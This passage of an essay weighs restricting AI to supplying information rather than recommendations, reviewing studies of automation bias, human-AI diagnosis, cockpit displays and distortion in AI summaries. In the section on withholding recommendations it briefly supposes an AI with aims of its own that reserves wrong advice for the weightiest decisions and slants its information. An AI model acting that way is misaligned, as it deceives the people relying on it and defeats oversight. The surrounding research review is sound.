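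OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI may keep these decisions for people on principle, or because AI is still worse at making them. METR's tests give some support to the second explanation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people keep these decisions only because they make them better than AI does, they will have less reason to keep them with each new model.

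### Schulman's leash

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) said in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI that outperforms people at nearly every job will create strong incentives to let it run companies, and perhaps armies and governments. It would decide faster than human managers and wouldn't need to be paid or motivated. He expected this pressure even if developers solve the problem of making AI do what they intend.

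Schulman proposed a "leash", though he called the idea deeply flawed. Developers would train the AI to ask a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start at once, since an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password also protects its user against fraud.

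The leash lets the AI propose actions, so it is less strict than the restriction, but Schulman still expected a lot of pressure to remove it because it slows things down. The quiz would also be slow for the decisions where it is most useful, since those need the most background. An AI that teaches the approver, chooses the facts and writes the quiz has many ways to influence the decision. Having someone else write the quiz would be safer but would take more work.

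Schulman was more worried about how regulators would use such a rule. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Every profession could press for similar protection, and the public would lose much of AI's potential benefit.

### When the machine judges better

The restriction can lead to wrong diagnoses as well as lost money. If an AI judges better than the person in charge, excluding its judgment makes some decisions worse, and patients or residents bear the harm.

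The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

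*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examines how this happens. In the study, 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities for each disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both assessments were based on the same image and the same shadow could mislead both. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to both.

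This experiment is a particular problem for the restriction because the AI gave only a forecast and left the judgment to the doctor, as the looser versions of the restriction require. A different form of aid might work better, but the loss here came from how doctors combined the AI's good information with their own.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with a chatbot in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with their usual references, either alone or alongside GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

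These results are old and come from old models, and later studies are more encouraging about human-AI teams. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided what to do for patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors added anything to what the model could do by itself.

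Written cases make an AI look more capable than it is, because somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. Trials in real clinics avoid this problem. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and they could see the AI's marks. The method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

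The restriction would forbid this arrangement, because the AI ranks the women and determines how much human attention each one gets. In a program that screens 100,000 women, the arrangement would detect about 140 more cancers. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, so the number may overstate the benefit. But a health service that turned the system off to keep judgment human would still have to justify that decision to patients.

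Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that read clinicians' notes during nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians who got the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The clinicians still made every decision, but the AI evaluated their choices and flagged which to reconsider, which the restriction doesn't allow.

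### Good advisers, and what happened in mathematics

Some people want to extend this to questions of strategy and policy, with AI advisers that have good judgment. Chris Leong argues for this in his prize-winning essays on training wise AI. The best argument for AI advisers is that their accuracy is easier to check than that of the advisers people use now. Ministers and executives rely on consultants, columnists and old friends, and hardly anyone records how often these people are right. An AI can answer hundreds of questions whose outcomes will soon be known, and a buyer can compare its score with another model's. This works less well for advice such as "build the levee higher", because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. METR's results also suggest that models are still weakest at judgments of this kind.

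Such a weakness can disappear quickly in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in his field, but could help an expert get unstuck. Fourteen months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a problem that had been open for decades. Their method finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

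This nearly reverses the restriction, because the AI judged which ideas were worth pursuing and the people did the explaining. If a rule had limited the model to summarizing earlier papers, the problem might well still be unsolved.

Mathematicians can accept this arrangement because they can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, often with a program such as Lean that verifies each step. This shows whether the theorem is true, but people may not understand the proof until much later. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems and found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate has no comparable way to check an adviser's reasons.

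There is a similar dispute in law. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) uses the name "Better Decision Argument" for one side's main claim, that people have a right to the better decision whether a human or a machine makes it. She replies that we may not know what counts as better, because a person can know all the facts and still be unsure what they ought to do. She calls this normative uncertainty. Building a machine usually means fixing its objective beforehand, and simply picking one ignores what is at stake if the choice is wrong.

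The levee town can illustrate her point. With a 0.3 chance of flood, staying has an expected loss of 1.5. Suppose the council is 60% confident that evacuating causes a harm of 1 and 40% confident that the harm is 3, because of the hospital. If the council programs in only the more likely figure, the machine will always evacuate the town, since 1 is less than 1.5. If the council weights both figures by its confidence in them, evacuating has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than 1.5, so the town should stay.

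A machine could do that weighing too if someone told it about the doubt, so Cox's argument is a stronger objection to fixed objectives than to machines. She is equally critical of a popular argument for human judges, that they can explain themselves. A judge who responds rationally to doubt about what the law ought to require will generally not give the kind of explanation that people demand from a machine. The case for the restriction is stronger for judging the harm of evacuating a hospital than for reading a mammogram.

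### When a rule can survive competition

Gwern concedes that regulation, or fear of very bad outcomes, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Radiology is a good test, since the software has been accurate on some tasks for years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in the field, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Licensing and liability rules are part of the reason, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. But radiologists also spend much of their time on work other than reading images, and software often does worse in a new hospital than in tests. So the rules have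 lasted partly because they protected work that machines couldn't yet do.

Rules that reserve medical decisions for doctors have lasted partly because a patient in Ohio needs a doctor licensed in Ohio. Every hospital there bears the same cost and can pass it on to patients and insurers, so none loses business by obeying. Lawmakers can change such a rule, as Utah has begun to do with its pilots of AI prescribing, but a single competitor can't undo it. Software companies and stock traders, however, have rivals abroad who don't have to follow local rules. Armies are in the hardest position, since slower decisions put them at a disadvantage they can't pass on to anyone. Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs of human control becoming a formality.

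Obeying the restriction also has to make financial sense for companies. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example decides 100,000 claims a year and would save $10 on each, or $1 million a year, by letting the AI decide. If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching it in a given year, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to remove the financial incentive to break the rule, and larger savings would require a larger fine.

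Catching the insurer would be difficult, because it can keep an employee who approves whatever the AI recommends, and its records will show that a person decided every claim. A regulator could look at how long each approval took and how often the employee disagreed with the AI, and could add test claims with deliberate mistakes. These checks cost less when there are fewer decisions to monitor, so a rule that covers a few grave decisions, such as detaining someone or closing a hospital, is far easier to enforce than one that covers every use of a chatbot.

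The levee town could keep the restriction more easily than any of these companies. It won't lose residents to a rival town that evacuates faster, and its mayor makes few decisions serious enough to need the rule, so the restriction could last for decades if voters wanted it. They would probably support it until a flood in which the AI had good reason to recommend evacuation but the town had forbidden it to do so.

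## Whether people decide better with information than with recommendations

A rule that lets an AI report a 0.3 chance of flood but not say "evacuate" is worth having only if people respond differently to the two messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow's perfectly rational judge would make the same decisions either way, but a tired mayor might read "evacuate" and stop checking the river gauges. If real people do this, a wrong recommendation should cause more harm than wrong information. Researchers have been testing that prediction since at least 1990.

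### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers distinguish a *status display*, which describes the situation and leaves the response to the operator, from a *command display*, which shows the operator what to do. In the levee town, a status display would read "seepage at the north end" and a command display would read "evacuate."

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) reports an early comparison in which participants in a simulated air-defense task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. The aid gave some of them an aircraft's status, some a recommendation, and some both. All three versions helped when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance dropped least among the people who had seen only the status. Having to decide for themselves whether to engage seems to have made them look again, which is a little surprising given how close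 "hostile" is to "fire".

The best-known test put pilots in simulated icy weather. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the two stalls need roughly opposite responses, so treating one as the other makes things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave nine pilots a status display showing where the ice was, nine a command display showing what to do, and nine no aid. According to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), all 27 were commercial pilots, and each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

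Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the displays were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than those with no aid. Performance suffered especially with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Bragg and colleagues give figures for stalls. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time, while pilots with one stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. At 70% reliability, that averages out to

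0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

so on this measure the pilots would have been safer with no aid. If they had gone on trusting it to the same extent, the aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time to break even. These figures combine the two displays, so they show how dangerous a wrong aid was, but not how much of the danger the status display removed.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested one information aid and three decision aids. Eighteen participants had to choose quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. The information aid listed the relevant data for the possible pairings. Of the decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one showed the top three, and one named the best. Participants decided faster with reliable automation than without automation.

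When the aids were right 80% of the time, their errors reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. A ranked list therefore had some of the same risk as a single recommendation, which supports treating ranking as a judgment role. But when the aids were right only 60% of the time, wrong information also reduced accuracy. Withholding recommendations helped most when the aid was good enough for people to trust but still made mistakes.

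### What happens when the automation fails

More automation generally improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the main evidence, the same researchers' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysis divided tasks into four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, and counted an aid as more automated if it did more within a stage or reached a later one.

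The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where 1 means performance always rose as automation increased and −1 means it always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. In the six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for selecting an action, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. The tradeoff was therefore steepest at the boundary between forecasting and ranking, which is also the limit set by looser versions of the restriction.

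This is the best single piece of evidence for drawing the line between information and recommendations, but it is weaker than the correlation of −0.90 makes it look. Only two of the six experiments contributed to that number. The analysis also counted only which condition did better, not by how much, so a correlation near −1 shows a consistent effect that could still be small.

"Breakdown" also meant only that the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. That covers a mayor whose screen goes blank, but not one whose AI confidently recommends the wrong thing. The meta-analysis counted cases where people followed wrong advice under situation awareness, meaning how well people know what is going on, and the correlation there was weaker, at −0.29. It also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. An AI that only analyses information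 can still leave people less able to cope without it.

### Explanations that don't name an answer

Designers of AI decision aids often add an explanation to each recommendation, hoping people will use it to check the recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people think about these explanations. They reasoned that someone who works through an explanation should learn from it and later do better without the AI.

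Participants made a series of decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, they saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. They chose better than people without help but showed no measurable learning. In the third experiment, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer, and they both chose better and learned. This supports the hope that limiting AI to explanations would keep people in practice, at least for facts simple enough to pick up in one sitting. The experiments were about learning, so they provide little evidence about what people do when the explanation is wrong.

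*Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) may be the closest test of the restriction itself. 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. The researchers then added a language model deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended calling the police, both groups followed it and sent the police to those men more often, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

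A small change of wording made a striking difference. The flag seems to have been harmless because people could easily disregard it, but they might disregard a correct flag just as easily. Switching from recommendations to flags would protect a hotline from a bad model, but the hotline might lose much of the benefit of a good one.

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) turns the idea into a general design called *evaluative AI*. He objects that a recommendation with an explanation gives people only the case for the machine's choice and leaves them to accept or reject it. In evaluative AI, the person proposes options and the machine supplies the evidence for and against each, so that the person can compare them. The machine can help narrow down a long list but doesn't make the final choice. A mayor inclined not to evacuate would read about both the levee's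 good inspection grade and the seepage, and could then ask for the evidence for and against a partial evacuation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version in *Towards the New XAI*, using a measure called *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

log [ P(*e* if *h* is true) / P(*e* if *h* is false) ]

A positive weight counts for the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a levee has a 0.1 chance of failing, or odds of 1 to 9, and seepage is four times as likely in a levee that is about to fail as in one that isn't. Finding seepage raises the odds of failure to 4 to 9, or a chance of about 0.31. Anyone given the starting chance and the weights can therefore calculate a forecast. A rule that allowed weighing evidence but banned forecasts would forbid only the final step of that calculation.

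Le and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with one of three aids: evidence for and against each price range, a recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. People given evidence for and against each range were the most accurate and the least likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. However, they were slightly more likely than people given recommendations to ignore the AI when it was right. The result is encouraging for Miller's design, but the participants were under no time pressure and had nothing at stake.

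In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a less favorable tradeoff with a chatbot. They asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read the chatbot's verdict and its reasons, while others read two of its explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

| What people read | Correct when the chatbot's verdict was right | Correct when its verdict was wrong |
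|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Hiding the chatbot's verdict raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when it was right. Showing people arguments for both sides helped no more than giving them relevant passages from a search. One likely reason is that a language model can argue fluently for a false claim. Weight of evidence at least has to reflect how strong each side is, whereas two essays of equal length can make a settled question look open.

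### Deciding before the AI answers

Designers can also keep the recommendation and make people think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. In one design, they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change theirs. In another, the AI's answer appeared only after a 30-second wait, and in the third, only if they asked for it.

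People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the recommendation and explanation at once, though they still followed it too often. They also liked the designs less and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance the most, which is a problem for a company that wants customers. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but a public agency has to rely on the staff it has, whether or not they enjoy it. Ji adds that this kind of research focuses on the professional who uses the aid and tends to neglect whether the person affected by the decision can question it.

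Recording an answer before seeing an AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will use the advice better. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer over the task, but they found the AI less useful. Answering first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers, which helps only if those answers are better than the AI's.

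In Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, participants chose before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation, then chose again. Their decisions improved, but they did not learn from this approach either. Perhaps they only checked whether the AI agreed with them. If so, withholding the recommendation does more to make people read an explanation carefully than having them choose first.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial with a recent chatbot, found little difference in scores between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and those who saw it afterward. The 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases, scoring 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional references. A hospital could accept a score three points lower if answering first keeps its doctors thinking, but the trial was too small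 to show whether the difference was real.

### What studies of language models have measured

Language models complicate the comparison because their explanations are themselves persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This favors an AI that gives sources for its claims over one that only explains them persuasively.

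*JudgmentLens*, the September 2026 system for reading court judgments, follows that principle. Sixteen people without legal training read one 14-page criminal judgment as an ordinary PDF and another with the system. With the system, they finished their comprehension questions in 10.4 minutes instead of 14.7 and reported a lower workload. They also rated their understanding of the decision higher, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.0. Their scores on the questions rose from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, but chance could explain that difference.

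People who feel they understand much more, when it isn't clear that they do, may check less carefully. The study can't show whether this happened, because the researchers had checked the explanations beforehand and didn't measure whether readers relied on the system too much or made better decisions. No group used an AI that recommended what to do. *JudgmentLens* is therefore evidence that a comprehension tool can save time and effort, but it doesn't show whether such a tool protects people's judgment.

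The same people then read a third judgment with access to the chatbot DeepSeek. One participant couldn't think what to ask it without already knowing which parts of the case mattered. Users of Miller's evaluative AI could have the same difficulty, because the design depends on them proposing options worth examining. An experienced flood engineer can do that, but a newly elected mayor may not think of asking about a partial evacuation, and an AI that only evaluates the user's proposals would not bring it up.

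### Experts under workload

Most of the experiments gave short, unfamiliar tasks to students or people recruited online. Experts might be better at resisting bad advice because they know more, or worse because they are busy and the aid has usually been right.

The main evidence that the laboratory results don't transfer comes from the nuclear industry. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness and didn't harm their performance during failures.

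Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve stuck while the computer system that guided the crews kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a stuck valve. In the awareness test, crews were asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews also reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. The point about the valve seems decisive, since nobody disputes that automation helps while it works. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open.

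Other studies of experienced operators have mixed results. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in railway signalling fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, though a middle level gave much of the benefit. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but that their performance dropped significantly with an imperfect aid. Detecting conflicts is a form of information analysis, so limiting AI to explaining and summarizing would still allow this kind of aid.

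Doctors also follow bad information. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 clinicians an AI's scores for how likely a patient was to have each of three conditions. Scores from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 73%. Scores from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations didn't fix this. The biased model only estimated how likely each condition was, without recommending treatment or making a decision.

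Experience helps people resist wrong recommendations, but not nearly enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms while shown a category they believed an AI had suggested. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. The study had no information-only group, so we can't tell from it whether a list of the features in each image would have led to fewer errors.

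In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice made them abandon an initially correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

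Wrong aids clearly harm experts' decisions too. There is much less evidence that experts decide better with information than with recommendations, because few studies have tested both on professionals. The icing experiment had only nine pilots in each group, and the hotline experiment had hundreds of clinicians, but they were reading calmly with no caller on the line.

### When withholding the recommendation pays

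Whether to withhold a recommendation depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the chatbot experiment, hiding the verdict gained 21 points on wrong cases and lost 14 on right ones. If *q* is the share of cases where the AI is wrong, hiding the verdict raises overall accuracy when

21*q* > 14(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is more than 0.4. For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, people would get about 84% of cases right with the verdict and 72% without it, assuming that they trusted it to the same extent. The comparison will tend to get worse for the restriction as models improve, because the cases in which it helps become rarer.

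Le and colleagues' result is more favorable because their two-sided evidence raised accuracy overall. How much people lose without a recommendation therefore depends on how well the information lets them find the answer themselves, which designers can improve. It also depends on their expertise, since experts lose less than novices.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the 5% example, withholding the verdict would still be worthwhile if a mistake made when the AI is wrong were about 13 times as harmful as one made when it is right. That could be true of an AI with aims of its own, because it would save its wrong advice for the decisions that mattered most. Such an AI could also slant the information it gave. No experiment here tested one; the researchers planted the errors or the model happened to make them.

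The better choice also depends on how much time there is. Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time to think. A mayor with two days' warning of a storm can read the evidence on both sides and write down a decision before asking what the AI would do. If the levee starts to give way during the night, the mayor will need to be told which streets to clear first.

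## Whether summaries and explanations can be neutral

Withholding an AI's recommendation protects people's judgment only if the information they still get doesn't push them towards one answer. Even the strictest supporters of this restriction would let an AI summarize and explain, so they need its summaries and explanations to be reasonably neutral.

A summary of the levee reports could mislead the mayor in several ways. It could contain an *error*, such as saying the levee passed its last inspection when it didn't. It could contain an *omission*, such as leaving out the ventilator patients on page 31. Its *framing*, the choice of words and emphasis, can also push a reader one way even when every statement is accurate. For example, "The levee has held in nine out of ten storms like this" and "the levee has failed in one out of ten storms like this" describe the same record, but the second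 would probably persuade more people to leave.

Errors are the easiest of these to catch, because the mayor's staff can check the facts. Framing is harder to notice, but a careful reader can look at the wording and ask how someone with a different opinion would have put it. Omissions are the hardest to catch, since nothing in the summary points to them.

A better summarizer leaves out less, but its rare omissions are more misleading. Suppose three in ten of the town's reports contain a problem serious enough to change a decision. If the summarizer mentions such problems only half the time, a mayor who reads a reassuring summary should still think there is an 18% chance that the report contains one. If it mentions them 19 times out of 20, the chance is

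0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 0.02

or about 2%. The mayor would be right to stop looking, and would then be completely unprepared on the one occasion in twenty when the summarizer missed a serious problem.

### The missing collision

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested AI summaries of a very simple 25-second animated clip in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, and collected five from each model for each of two nearly identical clips. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries never mentioned the collision. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Some added cars and pedestrians that weren't in the clip, and one stated that the pedestrian did not enter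 the road.

Twenty summaries of two clips can't establish a general error rate, and stronger models are now available. Video is probably harder to summarize than text, since a model that reads "the car struck a pedestrian" in a police report is unlikely to leave it out. But the summaries were long and detailed, so someone who had only them would have had no reason to suspect a collision. Sim, Eiger and Kohno had asked for the kind of neutral account that the restriction allows.

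The second half of the study tested how a wrong summary affects someone who saw the event. The researchers showed 331 people one of the clips, and a day or two later gave them a summary to read before a memory test. They had edited the summaries so that some named the wrong road sign, a yield sign for people who had seen a stop sign or the reverse. Given two choices, 83.6% of the people who read a correct summary picked the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a wrong one.

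Guessing would have produced about 50%, so some people must have chosen the wrong sign because they had read about it. 96.6% remembered whether the clip took place in daytime or at night, so they had not forgotten it as a whole. The 39-point gap overstates the damage, because a correct summary also reminds people of the right answer.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary did not protect their memories from distortion, and neither did their familiarity with AI or their level of trust in it. This weakens the idea that a person will catch the AI's mistakes. Reading an AI summary of a levee's condition could change what an engineer who walked along it last week remembers seeing, even though that engineer seems the ideal person to check the summary. The engineer should write up the visit before reading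 anything the AI has produced.

SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found much the same effect without AI. They showed people slides of a car accident, then misled them about the same two road signs. In the new study, people accepted the wrong sign just as often when they thought a human had written the summary. AI matters here mainly because it can produce many more summaries.

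The memory experiment also tested only errors, so it doesn't show that a witness will forget the collision after reading a summary that omits it. Most witnesses would surely notice the omission, but the mayor wouldn't, having not been there.

### Findings that lose their limits

Some omissions turn a true statement into a false one. Suppose an engineering study finds that clay levees built before 1950 tend to leak after three days of high water. If a summary leaves out "clay" and "built before 1950", a mayor with a modern levee may evacuate a town that was safe.

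Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of mistake in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the original texts did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all of them are now well out of date and the trend may not have continued.

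PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* reports that models told to "avoid inaccuracies" were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize as models simply asked for a summary. Nobody knows why. One suggestion is that a reminder about accuracy makes a model write in a more authoritative style, with fewer qualifications. A town therefore can't assume that telling a model to be accurate will make its summaries more accurate, and has to compare summaries written with and without the instruction.

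### When the facts are right and the slant isn't

Models also change the tone of what they summarize. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews with the originals. Most models it tested changed the framing in about 15% of cases, for example from neutral to positive, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that, in the same project, people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. Omission may explain some of that difference, because a short positive summary also leaves out complaints that readers of the original reviews would have seen.

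Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied what happens when people can read both a summary and the material behind it. They showed 278 people in the United States four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. After reading the product description, half of the participants saw an AI summary of the reviews and then some of the reviews, while the other half saw the reviews first. At each stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers had made reversed versions of real summaries, for example by changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow".

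The summaries moved people's opinions in the direction of the slant, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. But the order mattered most, with a summary having more influence when people read it first and the reviews having about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even in some cases where the summary had influenced them more, so asking users whether an AI summary swayed them is a poor way to find out.

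Reversing a description of a camera's autofocus changes the facts as well as the framing. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested framing separately by using only factually accurate summaries. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to create Ethnic Studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The readers then gave opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

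| Summary | Readers' average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a conservative slant | 3.36 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a liberal slant | 3.67 |

The default summary matters most for the restriction, because nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. It still moved readers by a tenth of a point relative to Wikipedia, about half as much as the deliberately liberal version did. This small effect was statistically significant for readers as a whole, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. They might, but readers could also get used to a chatbot's slant and discount it, and the experiment lasted only two summaries.

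The comparison also doesn't establish which summary was neutral. It shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia lead readers to slightly different opinions, and a conservative reader could conclude that both are slanted, one a little more than the other. Measuring slant always requires a reference text, and people who disagree about strikes will also disagree about which text to use.

Choosing a format raises the same difficulty. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested AI summaries of discussions on a simulated version of Reddit. When the summary gave the percentage of commenters on each side, readers moved towards the majority. When it described the arguments in prose, readers could mistake a lopsided discussion for an evenly balanced one, and they changed their minds less. Both kinds of summary can be accurate. A designer has to pick one of them or another format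 with its own effects, and so can't avoid influencing readers to some extent.

### Explaining as a way of persuading

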